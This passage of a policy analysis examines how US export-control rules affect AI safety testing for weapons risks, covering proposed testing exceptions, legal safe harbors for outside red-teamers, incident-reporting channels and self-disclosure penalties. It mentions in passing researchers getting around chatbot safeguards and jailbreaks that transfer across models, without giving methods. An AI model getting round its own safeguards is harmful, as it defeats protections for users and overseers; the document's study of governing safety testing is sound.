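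The first would limit the foreign participants to people from specified low-risk jurisdictions. The agencies would have to decide how to treat someone with more than one nationality, which the EAR and the ITAR now handle differently. The AI Diffusion Rule instead considered where the employer was headquartered. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* explains that the rule's controls on model weights exempted deemed exports to "permanent regular employees" of companies headquartered in a favored group of countries. A testing exception based on the employer's headquarters would be easier for a company to administer, but it might exclude a freelance specialist whom a developer hires for a month.

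The organization would also need to have biosecurity protocols, screen its personnel, keep its evaluation records for government review, and undergo periodic audits. The records and audits would let the government check releases of information afterward instead of beforehand. That is a real loss of control, since an audit can't retrieve a protocol that a contractor has already leaked. It still seems a reasonable tradeoff for screened people in allied countries, particularly if the alternative is testing without the right expert.

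The proposal doesn't say who would approve organizations. One possible answer comes from *Response to AI Regulatory Reform RFI*, a submission to the White House by the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (Hopkins, Mehta and Cicero, 2025). Hopkins and colleagues ask CAISI to write biosecurity standards for AI models, and an existing federal laboratory accreditation program to accredit outside evaluators who would certify companies against those standards. Their plan is meant to reduce developers' exposure to private lawsuits, and they don't discuss export controls, but BIS and DDTC could use the same accreditation to decide who qualifies for an exception. They also warn that developers who can choose among private certifiers will look for the most lenient one, and that CAISI can't test a large number of models by itself. An approval process with too few staff would bring back the delays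 that the exception is meant to remove.

The proposed ITAR exemption would change far more than the BIS exception, though it is probably also harder to obtain. Nearly every release of ITAR technical data to a foreign person now needs authorization. But if BIS limited its exception to low-risk countries, many of the people it covered would be from Australia Group countries and could already receive much of the biological technology without a license.

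### OpenAI's request of October 2025

OpenAI made its request in a memo from its chief global affairs officer to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (Lehane, 2025). Most of the memo's eleven pages are about electricity and industrial policy, and only a single bullet point covers export controls. In it, OpenAI asks the office to direct BIS and DDTC either to grant general authorizations for "exports" and "deemed exports" related to AI safety work or to confirm that none are required. The work would cover chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and "other sensitive domains".

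A general authorization would permit conduct that the rules otherwise restrict, as an exception does. A confirmation that no authorization is required would be guidance about what the rules already mean, so it would be quicker to issue and easier to withdraw. For some tests, such a confirmation would also be hard to reconcile with the regulations. For example, it would be difficult for DDTC to say that a non-public method of weaponizing anthrax is not technical data when the person reading it works on safety.

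OpenAI asked for more than Bloomfield and colleagues did five weeks later, and offered less in return. OpenAI mentions "vetted personnel" but proposes no limits on nationality, no record-keeping and no audits. Lehane also doesn't describe any test that was delayed by a license application. A short policy memo might well leave such things out, but without them the request is better evidence of what OpenAI wants than of how much the rules obstruct it.

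In a second bullet point, OpenAI asks the Justice Department for immunity, but only for child-safety testing. Companies would have to work under strict containment, with protocols approved by the department's child exploitation section or a similarly reputable body. OpenAI therefore knew it could ask for conditional protection from prosecution, but it didn't ask for this for weapons testing. It also didn't ask the Energy Department for anything on nuclear tests.

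### What the agencies have done since

Neither agency appears to have granted the request or adopted the proposal by the end of November 2026, although both issued substantial rules that autumn. BIS's summary of its November rule covers chips, data centers and the end of the AI Diffusion Rule. Neither that summary nor Holland & Knight's account of the rule mentions an exception for safety testing.

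DDTC proposed broad changes to the ITAR on October 1, 2026. They include a new exemption that would let foreign-made defense equipment leave the United States temporarily so that its manufacturer or a service provider can repair, calibrate or test it, according to National Law Review's *Proposed Rule on Broad Revisions to ITAR and its U.S. Munitions List* (2026). The exemption isn't for AI safety testing, and Legal 500's summary, *DDTC Publishes ITAR Omnibus Amendments Proposed Rule* (2026), doesn't mention AI evaluations either.

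The proposal could also help developers slightly. According to Mondaq's *Department Of State Proposes Targeted ITAR And USML Decontrols* (2026), it would clarify that the Munitions List excludes unclassified descriptions of what a product does, as long as they don't explain how it does it. This would make harmless answers easier to recognize, but it wouldn't cover the answers that matter in a weapons test, which do explain how. DDTC also asked for comments by November 30 on technical data in normal commercial use, which let developers raise the problem of model outputs.

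### A test with three nationalities

Suppose a US laboratory is testing an unreleased model for biological and nuclear risk. Its team includes American staff, a Canadian employee in San Francisco, and a British evaluator who works for a private firm in London. The Canadian and the Briton have each held only one citizenship, and none of the controlled information is public.

| Step | Approval needed now | What would remain under the proposal |
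|---|---|---|
| The Canadian and the Briton read answers on producing ricin | Probably none, because both countries are in the Australia Group | Nothing |
| They read answers on weaponizing anthrax | DDTC authorization for each of them | Nothing, if they and the laboratory meet the conditions |
| An American colleague elicits those answers | Probably none, but BIS hasn't confirmed it | Nothing, if BIS gives the confirmation |
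| The Canadian and the Briton read answers on unclassified nuclear technology | Possibly approval from the Energy Department, or from BIS for items with civilian uses | Any Energy Department approval |
| Anyone on the team reads a nuclear weapon design | Energy Department approval, for the Americans too | The same approval |
| The laboratory circulates one report on all of this | Every approval above | The Energy Department's approvals |

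The second row shows the proposal's main benefit, and the last three show its main gap. Bloomfield and colleagues ask BIS and DDTC to address chemical, radiological and nuclear evaluations as well, since developers usually run them at the same time. But neither agency can authorize the release of Restricted Data.

A real test can also mix cases that the rows keep separate. An evaluator may ask about ricin production, which needs no license in this example, and the model may go on to explain how to disperse the toxin as a weapon. The answer could then move from the EAR to the ITAR while the British evaluator is reading it. Until there is an ITAR exemption, a cautious laboratory would have an American read each answer first, or get DDTC's authorization even for tests it expects to fall under the EAR.

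The laboratory could keep the nuclear results in a separate report for people with the right approvals. This would protect the rest of the test, but somebody would still have to read an answer to find out whether it contains a weapon design. The most workable solution is probably for Energy Department staff with security clearances to run the nuclear part of the test.

### Why one agency's permission isn't enough

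Like any other assurance from BIS, an exception would not protect a developer if DDTC later decided that an answer contained ITAR technical data. This is the best reason for giving the BIS exception and the DDTC exemption closely matching conditions. If the conditions were the same, a developer that met them would be safe even if it had misjudged which regime applied. Otherwise, it would have to classify each answer before knowing which conditions to follow, which nobody can do reliably while a test is running.

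Prosecutors' freedom to act depends on the legal instrument. A release that meets a valid exception in the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) doesn't violate the EAR, so the Justice Department has no EAR offense to charge. It could still dispute whether the company met the exception's conditions, or bring a case under the Arms Export Control Act or the Atomic Energy Act. Prosecutors have more freedom under guidance and non-enforcement policies because the underlying prohibition still applies. But they would struggle to prove that a company acted willfully if it had followed an agency's written advice.

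OpenAI tried to get around the problem by writing to the White House, which can press several departments to act together. But its Office of Science and Technology Policy doesn't administer export controls, so permission would still have to come from the agencies that do. A presidential order could tell BIS, DDTC, the Energy Department and the Justice Department to adopt matching policies within the limits of their statutes. Only Congress could go beyond those limits, for example by creating a testing exception to the rules on Restricted Data.

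### Outside researchers

Independent researchers who test released models have further legal worries. A researcher who gets around a chatbot's safeguards might face a claim under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which punishes unauthorized access to computers, or section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which restricts breaking the technical protections on copyrighted works. The developer's terms of service may also forbid the test, in which case the company can close the researcher's account or sue.

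In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues proposed that developers offer researchers who act in good faith a legal safe harbor, which would protect them from lawsuits by the company, and a technical one, which would protect their accounts from suspension. They reported that companies had suspended researchers without warning or appeal, and warned that researchers might study milder attacks because they are unsure of the consequences. They drew this warning from informal discussions among themselves and their colleagues, and didn't measure how often this happens. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter supporting the proposal.

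The Justice Department had already given security researchers some protection in 2022, when it said that prosecutors should not charge good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The policy's definition of such research covers testing for "a security flaw or vulnerability", which fits a stolen password much better than a chatbot that explains how to make ricin. HackerOne, a company that runs programs for reporting software flaws, asked the department to clarify how the policy applies to AI. HackerOne's chief legal officer, Ilona Cohen, says in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* (2026) that the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research".

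HackerOne has since written its own safe harbor for AI research. Companies that adopt it promise not to take legal action over good-faith research and to support researchers if third parties bring claims over authorized work. Adoption is voluntary, and CyberScoop reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have generally kept tighter control of outside testing. OpenAI selects and commissions its own network of testers. Anthropic's disclosure policy allows only the steps "minimally required" to prove that a vulnerability exists. This limit is sensible for a software bug, but a weapons evaluation has to go further because it measures how much of the whole task the model can do.

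In *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) proposed that Congress extend a bill that would protect research on social media platforms to cover generative AI as well. One reason was that several companies had indicated that they wouldn't change their policies until the government made them. The paper also claimed that safety testing "does not entail additional safety risks". This is too strong for weapons tests, because the transcript of a successful test may itself be usable as instructions.

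None of these protections deals with export controls. A company that promises not to sue a researcher still can't waive the government's rules. If an American academic gets a model to describe a non-public method of weaponizing anthrax and emails the transcript to a coauthor in Switzerland, that may be an ITAR export, even if the developer invited the research and the Justice Department's computer-crime policy covers it. International teams are common in the field. Bloomfield and colleagues mention a paper in *Science*, with authors at American, Swiss and British institutions, that exposed weaknesses in the screening of synthetic DNA orders and helped fix them.

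A broad research safe harbor could even increase the developer's own legal exposure. If the developer invites researchers anywhere in the world to extract dangerous answers and they succeed, it will be harder for the developer to argue that it did not expect the resulting exports.

The proposed export exceptions also would not help most independent researchers, because they are for approved organizations that can screen staff, keep records and pass audits. Longpre and colleagues wanted to widen access beyond people with connections to the companies, while export rules limit who receives the information. Trusted institutions might serve both aims. They suggest that developers let universities or nonprofits decide which researchers get protected accounts. If BIS and DDTC approved the same institutions under their exceptions, a researcher without a company's backing could get account protection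 and export permission through one institution, though the Energy Department would still have to authorize any work with Restricted Data.

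## Reporting to the government and protecting the report

Advance permission covers tests that a developer has planned, but it does little for a developer that discovers its released model has been giving foreign users a non-public method of weaponizing anthrax. The exports have already happened, and the developer has to decide whom to tell, how soon, and in how much detail.

No existing channel fits this case well. A developer that may have broken the rules can report itself to BIS through a voluntary self-disclosure, in the hope of a lighter penalty. But that report goes to the Office of Export Enforcement, whose agents investigate violations. A developer that only suspects its model can produce controlled information, and knows of no foreign recipient, has no violation to disclose and no obvious office to contact.

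### Two proposals for AI developers

Two proposals from 2024 would give such a company somewhere to report. One, coordinated disclosure of dual-use capabilities, borrows from software security, where people who find a flaw tell those who can fix it before they tell the public. A dual-use capability is a model's ability to do something with serious security consequences, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. Developers, hired testers and independent researchers would report evidence of such capabilities to a coordinator, preferably a government office created by Congress. The coordinator would sort the reports and pass them to "defenders", the agencies and companies able to act on them.

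This proposal estimates that there would be between 100 and 1,000 reports a year, and that 15 people with a budget of about $8 million could handle them. It favors mandatory reporting but also describes a voluntary version, in which the government would sign agreements with developers and other finders on how officials may use the information.

Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, concentrate on who should see what. Government would receive everything, including a model's architecture and training methods. Other developers and independent experts would receive only information about risks and safeguards, and a developer that contributed nothing would get nothing back. (Three of the ten authors did the work at Google DeepMind, so they know what developers worry about and also share some of their interests.)

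Export rules would complicate this plan. Kolt and colleagues would share biosecurity results with rival developers and outside experts, including evidence that a model can explain how to acquire or synthesize a controlled agent. Sending that evidence to a foreign expert could be another unlicensed export, so a safe harbor for controlled information would need a much shorter list of recipients.

The two proposals also conflict on trade secrets. The coordinated disclosure proposal would keep architecture, training data and training techniques out of reports, because thieves would want these details and defenders rarely need them. That seems right for a report about a controlled answer, since an official can judge an anthrax protocol without knowing how the developer trained the model.

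### From discovery to closure

A safe harbor could draw on both proposals, but it would first have to define what triggers a report. A developer's reasonable belief that the model has given, or could give, controlled information to someone not permitted to have it is a more useful trigger than proof of a violation, which would come too late because an agency may need weeks to classify the model's answer. This trigger would cover near misses, which Kolt and colleagues also want developers to report. If an unreleased model explains the anthrax method to an American tester in a US office, no export has occurred, but the government would want to know before the model is launched.

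The designers of coordinated disclosure warned that when the trigger for reporting is vaguely defined, some companies report everything and swamp the office, while others stay quiet for fear that a report will fall outside the legal protection. A published list of subjects with examples would help, but for nuclear weapons, a detailed list could itself be classified.

Some reports are mandatory. The ITAR require anyone who knows of an export of technical data to China, Iran or another proscribed country to inform DDTC immediately. A safe harbor that protected only voluntary reports would not cover developers in some of the most serious cases. It should therefore give prompt mandatory reports the same protection as voluntary ones.

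Employees and outside testers may want to report when the company won't. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical case in which worried staff at an AI company don't know whom to contact, and recommends a government hotline whose staff can recognize an AI emergency. IAPS's *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, a think tank's comment on a BIS plan for regular reports from developers, also includes a voluntary reporting pathway for individual staff and third parties. Individuals who report should have personal protection, because only individuals can go to prison.

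The full report on the anthrax answer would need to include:

- the model and version, and who has access to it;
- the prompts, the answers, and the steps the tester took to get past the safeguards;
- what the company's logs reveal about similar answers to real users, and where those users were;
- what the company has done so far to stop the answers;
- how much the model adds to what people can already find without it.

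Kolt and colleagues include that last item as a measure of risk. It also bears on whether the answer is controlled at all.

Cyber incident rules offer a possible model for the deadline. According to National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion*, companies in critical sectors will have to report a serious cyber incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing that it has occurred, report a ransom payment within 24 hours, and send supplements as they learn more. The rule was still under White House review in October 2026 and will probably take effect in early 2027. A 72-hour deadline would suit a short notice about a controlled answer but be unrealistic for a full technical account. Reporting on a fixed schedule works even less well because, as IAPS pointed out, quarterly reports can miss a sudden breakthrough.

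No single office can assess the whole report. BIS, DDTC or the Energy Department would decide whether the answer is controlled, and government scientists would judge whether the method works. Only the developer can search its logs for other recipients. The receiving office would mostly coordinate this work and keep it on schedule. A small staff can do that if the agencies have agreed in advance on who answers which question.

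The developer should get a dated receipt at once so it can later prove that it reported on time. After that it needs a decision on which rules apply, instructions on who may keep the transcripts, and eventually a letter closing the matter. It might not get an explanation. Confirming that a model's weapon design is correct would give the developer information that the model couldn't provide, and the confirmation may be classified. Officials might therefore say only that the model should stop answering a certain class of question. Engineers would find it hard to test a fix with so little information, so each large developer would benefit from having a few employees with security clearances.

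Other developers may have the same problem, because a jailbreak that works on one model often works on several. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 12 systems for reporting AI flaws, found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors. The receiving office could send other developers a warning that names the type of weakness but leaves out the model's answer.

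### When the report is itself controlled

A person who reports a software bug can normally attach the evidence. Here the evidence may be the very thing that the law restricts.

The problem is manageable for information under the EAR or ITAR, because giving it to an American official in the United States isn't an export. The developer risks exporting it before the official receives it, if a Canadian engineer drafts the report, an outside law firm gives it to a foreign associate, or somebody sends it by ordinary email to a server abroad.

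Restricted Data is much harder to report, because even an American needs authorization to receive it. A developer that pastes a plausible bomb design into a government web form may have put a nuclear secret on an unclassified network and shown it to whoever reads the submission. The developer also can't reliably tell whether a model's output contains Restricted Data, since the guides that officials use to decide which weapon details are secret are often classified themselves.

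Images of child sexual abuse raise a similar problem, because even possessing or submitting the evidence can be a crime. Longpre and colleagues found that few of the 12 systems warned reporters about this. Their own form first asks whether the report involves such material and, if so, refers the person to the appropriate authorities instead of accepting the report. It stores nothing on a server by default. They built the form with feedback from 49 experts at 32 organizations, including child-safety specialists who had warned that reporters might distribute illegal material by accident.

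### A notice first and the details later

The same precaution could work for weapons information if the developer reported in two stages. Within 72 hours, it would send a notice with no technical content, which an official without a clearance could read on an ordinary computer. The notice would give the company, the model, the date of discovery and a contact person. It would state whether the public can use the model, whether the developer thinks a foreign person has received the information, and which broad field the information concerns, such as "biological" or "nuclear". It would leave out the prompts, the answers, and any description of what the model got right.

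The receiving office would reply within a day or so with instructions for the full report. The developer could send export-controlled material through an encrypted upload that only US persons can open. For anything that might be Restricted Data, cleared Energy Department staff could visit the developer and read the transcript there, so that nobody makes another copy. In the meantime, the developer would preserve the logs and limit access to people who have already seen the material, without asking other colleagues for their opinion.

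Export control already has a similar procedure. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) and the Directorate of Defense Trade Controls (DDTC) both accept a short initial notification of a possible violation, followed by a full account within 180 days at BIS and 60 days at DDTC. The interval is mainly meant to give companies time to investigate, not to preserve secrecy. Six months would be far too long for a public model that is still giving out the answer, but the agencies could reuse the format.

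The main weakness of such a brief notice is that it is hard to prioritize. "Biological, public model, possible foreign recipients" could describe a weaponization protocol or a slightly too detailed answer about vaccines. Developers could add a severity score from a scale agreed beforehand, though they would be rating their own incidents. Even naming the scientific field may reveal some information, but a broad label is probably an acceptable compromise because the office receiving the notice needs to know which kind of expert to call.

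### What the report needs protection from

A developer that sends a full report gives the government most of what it would need for a case against it. The report therefore needs a use limitation, a promise that officials won't use the information against the developer. If the promise covers only the document, investigators can read it, learn which logs to subpoena, and build the same case from those. The promise should therefore also cover evidence that officials derive from the report. It should still let them use whatever they obtain independently, because otherwise a company that learned of an investigation could report quickly and make the evidence unusable.

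DDTC and the Justice Department would have to make the same promise as BIS, or Congress would have to bind all three by statute. The protection would normally exclude deliberate violations and false reports.

The public could also request the report under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA). FOIA already exempts trade secrets, confidential commercial information and properly classified material, but officials apply these exemptions case by case, and a requester can challenge them in court. A statute that specifically exempts these reports would be more dependable. It would also protect the public, because a collection of reports would be a guide to which models reveal which secrets.

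Private lawsuits are another worry. Most federal appeals courts have held that a company that voluntarily gives a privileged document to the government can't later withhold it from private plaintiffs. An agency's promise to keep a legal memo confidential doesn't bind those plaintiffs or the judge. Only Congress can reliably preserve the privilege. Until it does, developers will probably have lawyers remove legal analysis from the reports, which takes time and leaves out the developers' explanation of why they think the answer is controlled.

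The last protection limits who inside government sees the report. Kolt and colleagues suggest that developers disclose dangerous capabilities to only some participating agencies. They would hide the developer's identity from competitors and outside experts but not from government offices with good security. A safe harbor could apply the same idea within a single agency, so that licensing officers and scientists see the report but enforcement agents don't.

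### Three working models

Americans already report aviation mistakes, cyber threats and weaknesses in infrastructure under legal protection.

| | Aviation Safety Reporting System | Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 | Protected Critical Infrastructure Information program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receiver | NASA, which doesn't regulate pilots | Department of Homeland Security, which passes reports to other agencies | The cybersecurity agency within Homeland Security |
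| Main protection | The aviation regulator can't use the report in enforcement, and waives the penalty if conditions are met | Limits on liability and regulatory use; FOIA exemption; privilege preserved | FOIA exemption; limits on use in civil suits and by regulators |
| Main exclusions | Accidents and crimes | Anything other than cyber threat information | Information unrelated to infrastructure security; criminal investigations |
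| Legal basis | Regulation and agency policy | Statute due to expire on December 11, 2026 | Statute with no expiry date |

**Aviation.** The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting program in 1975, but pilots were wary of reporting their own mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licenses. NASA took over collecting the reports the next year. Its analysts, many of them retired pilots and controllers, remove the names and return a dated slip to the sender as proof of filing. FAA regulations bar the agency from using a report, or information derived from it, in an enforcement action.

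The FAA also waives the penalty, though not the finding of a violation, if the pilot reported within 10 days and the violation was inadvertent. The pilot must also have had no violation in the previous five years, and the incident must not reveal a lack of competence. The program does not cover accidents or crimes, and NASA forwards reports of either to the authorities with the names attached.

An AI scheme could copy the NASA program's separate receiver, dated slip, and ban on using derived information, but anonymity would be much harder to copy. Only a handful of companies build the most capable models, so an analyst could often guess the developer from the answer alone, and the government has to know which model to worry about. An AI office would also receive far fewer reports than NASA, which was receiving roughly 100,000 a year by the late 2010s. The AI total would be perhaps a hundredth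 of that on the high estimate for coordinated disclosure, so the office would learn less from patterns across reports and depend more on investigating each one properly.

**Cybersecurity.** Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* reports that Congress passed the Act after discussing with stakeholders the need for a framework that protects those who share information. Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026* lists FOIA exemptions, limits on liability for sharing, and safeguards against the waiver of legal privileges. Mayer Brown (2025) adds antitrust protection and restrictions on regulatory use. Together, these cover nearly everything an AI developer would want, and the antitrust protection would let rival companies warn each other about a shared weakness.

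The Act itself would rarely cover the anthrax report. It protects "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures", which might include a jailbreak technique but hardly a method of weaponizing a bacterium. Its limit on regulatory use applies only to a company's "lawful activities", which don't include an unlicensed export. The Department of Homeland Security also passes the information to six other departments and offices, including enforcers such as Commerce and Justice, rather than restricting their access. Congress could copy the Act's protections for privilege and against public-records requests almost word for word, but it would have to write a new limit on regulatory use.

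The Act's recent history shows the risk of relying on temporary protection. It expired on September 30, 2025. Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) reports that it lapsed briefly during that autumn's government shutdown and again early in 2026. In February 2026 Congress renewed it until September 30, 2026, and Wiley Connect's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* notes that the renewal was retroactive to the original expiry. The renewal therefore protected companies that had kept sharing, but they couldn't have known that when they shared. A further stopgap extends the Act to December 11, 2026.

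As of early December 2026, Congress had not settled on a long-term renewal of the Act. The House version of the annual defense bill would extend it through 2035, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. In the Senate, Rand Paul insists that a long-term renewal include a provision on speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). The Senate majority leader took a first step on December 3 toward a funding package that might include the defense bill, according to Richman's *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA* (2026). Negotiators hadn't released its text.

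The uncertainty seems to have affected what companies do, although the evidence is thin. *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Temporarily Extended* (Alger, 2026) cites a security firm's technology chief, who says that some organizations stopped sharing threat information entirely during the 2025 lapse but doesn't name or count them. According to Federal News Network, industry groups also told House leaders that GOLD EAGLE, the Treasury Department's new clearinghouse for AI cybersecurity, depends on the Act's protections. The groups were lobbying for renewal, but their claim is plausible. A developer's lawyers would hesitate to submit a report admitting fault if the law protecting it might expire before anyone reads the report.

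The Protected Critical Infrastructure Information program, which Congress created in 2002, has been more stable. A company that voluntarily submits information, such as a weak point in a power grid, attaches a statement asking for protection. Once program staff check that the submission qualifies and mark it, it is exempt from federal and state public-records laws. If the company submitted it in good faith, nobody may use it directly in a civil lawsuit without the company's written consent. Submitting it doesn't waive privilege or trade-secret protection. A federal employee who knowingly leaks it can go to prison for up to a year.

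The marking is the feature most worth copying because it stays with the document as it moves between offices, so an official who receives it third-hand still knows the rules. An AI report could carry a similar mark alongside any export-control or classification label. The program also lets a company give information orally and then request protection in writing within 15 days. This resembles the two-stage report and would suit a developer's first call.

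The program's protections have gaps that would matter more to an AI developer than to a power company. The government may use the information in a criminal investigation, and the word "directly" leaves room for lawsuits based on leads from it. A report that an agency could have compelled may not count as voluntary. The anthrax answer has only a loose connection to infrastructure, although a model that can find flaws in a grid's control software would fit the program quite well.

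### Whether the receiver should also be the enforcer

NASA's role suggests that people report more freely to an office that can't punish them. The volume of aviation reports doesn't prove this, because pilots also earn a penalty waiver by filing, and the two effects are hard to separate. Still, the waiver would probably attract fewer pilots if they had to send their reports to FAA investigators.

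For AI, the obvious equivalent is CAISI, which tests models by agreement with developers and cannot fine them. The coordinated disclosure proposal made the same argument for CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, saying that companies might worry less about reporting to a body that isn't a regulator. It also listed BIS as a candidate because of its experience with export controls, and IAPS suggested that BIS could become a clearinghouse for safety information.

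The main reasons for having developers report to BIS are its speed and competence. BIS can tell a developer whether the EAR cover an answer, license a foreign specialist to help with the repair, and order a company to stop an export. CAISI would have to ask someone else to do each of these. If a public model is still explaining how to weaponize anthrax, a week's delay while offices exchange letters could do more harm than a few companies' reluctance to report.

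Kolt and colleagues want a government recipient to have secure systems, technical competence, the resources and legal authority to respond, and independence. Any single office will struggle to offer all of these. BIS is useful in an emergency because it has the authority to respond, but that authority also makes developers' lawyers nervous.

A separate receiver with a narrow emergency rule is probably the better arrangement. CAISI would take the first notice and manage the case, except that possible Restricted Data would go straight to cleared Energy Department staff. If the developer hadn't stopped a dangerous answer from reaching the public, CAISI would have to alert the agency with power to act, and the use limitation would still apply to whatever it passed on. BIS's licensing officers already work in a different branch from its enforcement agents, so BIS could give technical answers without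 opening a case. But CAISI and both branches of BIS answer to the same Secretary of Commerce, who could remove an internal barrier with a memo, so a developer would have good reason to want that barrier in a statute.

The protection would still need an exception for crimes, which would be awkward to apply. NASA can forward the occasional report of a crime because few pilots' mistakes are criminal. In export cases, whether a violation is civil or criminal depends on what the company knew, and a developer with one careless email in its files can't be sure which kind it has committed. The receiving office could reduce this uncertainty by letting a lawyer describe the facts without naming the client and ask whether the protection would apply. But there are so few frontier developers that the lawyer would have to describe the model very vaguely to avoid identifying the client.

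## Reduced penalties after a disclosed violation

A developer whose released model has given controlled information to foreign users can already get lighter treatment by reporting the violation. BIS, DDTC and the Justice Department each have a policy on voluntary self-disclosure. But they wrote these policies for ordinary exporters, and the policies work much less well for a model that may give out the same information again.

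### BIS

BIS's *Enforcement and Protective Measures* sets out two tracks. A minor or technical violation, such as a lost record, is one with no aggravating factors. The company sends a short account, can combine a quarter's worth of these violations in one filing, and generally hears back within 60 days. BIS then either takes no action or sends a warning letter.

A significant violation has at least one aggravating factor, such as recklessness or harm to national security. The company must notify the Office of Export Enforcement as soon as possible and send a full account within 180 days. The office's director can extend the deadline, and in return can require interim compliance measures or a longer period for the government to bring a case. BIS recommends reviewing the previous five years of exports, and it gives no credit for violations the company leaves out. A company that isn't sure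 which track applies should use this one.

BIS gives credit only if senior management authorized the disclosure. The report must also reach BIS's enforcement office before any federal agency has learned substantially the same information from another source and opened an inquiry. If a developer tests its models jointly with CAISI, and CAISI finds the controlled answer first and starts an inquiry, the developer's later report might earn no credit. A report sent only to CAISI wouldn't earn credit either, so a safe harbor in which developers report to CAISI would need BIS to treat notice to CAISI as notice to its own enforcement office.

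If a company finds a significant violation and chooses not to disclose it, BIS counts that as an aggravating factor, which can increase the penalty. A company that never looked for violations hasn't made that choice, but if it had reason to know of the violation, BIS can still count that against it.

### DDTC

DDTC's policy is less specific. The State Department's *Voluntary disclosures* rule has no formula or percentage reduction. Under the rule, a disclosure "may be considered a mitigating factor", while failure to report "will be an adverse factor", so the harm from not reporting is more certain than the benefit of reporting.

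A company should notify DDTC immediately and has 60 calendar days to complete the disclosure. NNSA explains that a request for more time must come in writing from a senior or specially empowered official and specify what information is missing and why. Under the State Department's *Voluntary Disclosures* (2007), the rule that set the deadline, a company that never files the full disclosure may lose credit for its first notice. The corrective measures the company describes must also respond directly to the violation, so a developer probably couldn't rely on a general account of its safety program.

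### The Justice Department's new policy

Until March 2026, the Justice Department's National Security Division, which handles criminal export cases, had its own disclosure policy. *DOJ's Superseding Policy Muddies Trade Crime Disclosures* (Fagell, Sandberg-Zakian and Van, 2026) explains that the division offered companies less leniency because it regarded export and sanctions offenses as uniquely serious. On March 10 the department replaced that policy with one for nearly all corporate crimes, and on March 30 the division confirmed that the new policy covers export control cases.

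The change benefits companies. According to Steptoe's *DOJ Confirms New Corporate Enforcement Policy Applies to Export Control and Sanctions* (2026), the presumed outcome used to be a non-prosecution agreement, in which prosecutors agree not to charge a company that meets certain terms. It is now a declination, in which they decline to prosecute.

Under the Justice Department policy described in Davis Polk's *DOJ Announces Self-Disclosure Policy* (2026), a company pays no fine if it discloses voluntarily, cooperates fully and fixes the problem in good time, and if there are no aggravating circumstances. It must still give up its proceeds from the offense. Covington's *DOJ Issues Department-Wide Criminal Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026) adds that a company whose disclosure narrowly fails to qualify can still get a penalty reduction of 50 to 75 percent. An earlier policy, which applied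 only to the department's Criminal Division, offered 75 percent.

Aggravating circumstances include the seriousness of the offense and past misconduct. The policy counts a criminal resolution for similar misconduct within the last five years, and Covington points out that it also counts similar misconduct the company "otherwise" engaged in, with no stated time limit. It's unclear whether the National Security Division will keep using the factors in its old policy, which included the extent of the threat to national security. That factor would count strongly against a developer whose model explained how to weaponize anthrax.

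The division issued its first declination under the policy in June 2026, to the German engineering company Bosch. Fox Rothschild's *DOJ's Corporate Enforcement Policy Is Tested and Shows Self-Disclosure Works* (2026) says the case concerned shipments to the Chinese company Huawei, and Erskine's *DOJ Declines $70 Million Export Control Case* (2026) puts it at $70 million. Prosecutors are evidently willing to apply the policy to a large export case. But these shipments went to a known customer, so the case gives little idea of how prosecutors would treat a violation involving a chatbot.

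An AI developer could easily report a violation to the wrong office. Disclosure to BIS or another regulator generally doesn't count as disclosure to the Justice Department, although a company that went to the regulator in good faith may still get credit. A developer surprised by its model's answer has little reason to write to prosecutors, but if they later decide it acted willfully, it may have lost its best chance at a declination. The department's policy also covers only companies, as A&O Shearman's *US DOJ Releases New Uniform Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026) notes, so it doesn't protect the employee who approved the release.

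The one advantage of the Justice Department's policy is that it isn't limited to export crimes, so a developer could use it for an offense involving Restricted Data, which the BIS and DDTC policies don't cover.

### What disclosure is worth on a $20 subscription

BIS publishes its method for setting civil penalties in settlements, so it's possible to estimate how much a disclosure reduces the penalty. Under BIS's *Guidance on Charging and Penalty Determinations in Settlement of Administrative Enforcement Cases*, the base penalty depends on whether the company disclosed the violation and whether the case is "egregious", or particularly serious. The enforcement director decides whether a case is egregious, looking mainly at whether the company acted willfully or recklessly, how much it knew about what was happening, and how much the violation harmed national security and other aims of the controls.

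The base penalty is up to the value of the transaction in an ordinary case and up to the statutory maximum for each violation in an egregious one. Disclosure halves either limit. BIS then raises or lowers the base penalty based on the other facts of the case, but never above the statutory maximum.

Suppose a foreign user pays $20 for a month's subscription and gets one answer that needed a license under the EAR. Then suppose the model gives 10,000 such answers, either to 10,000 subscribers or to one. The statutory maximum for these answers is $374,474 per violation. The table counts each subscription payment once and each answer as a separate violation.

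| Maximum base penalty | Ordinary, disclosed | Ordinary, not disclosed | Egregious, disclosed | Egregious, not disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | $10 | $20 | $187,237 | $374,474 |
| 10,000 answers to 10,000 subscribers | $100,000 | $200,000 | $1.87 billion | $3.74 billion |
| 10,000 answers to one subscriber | $10 | $20 | $1.87 billion | $3.74 billion |

Disclosing a violation halves every penalty figure, but a finding that the case is egregious multiplies the penalty for a single answer by about 18,700. The developer's lawyers would therefore care much more about that finding than about the reduction for disclosure.

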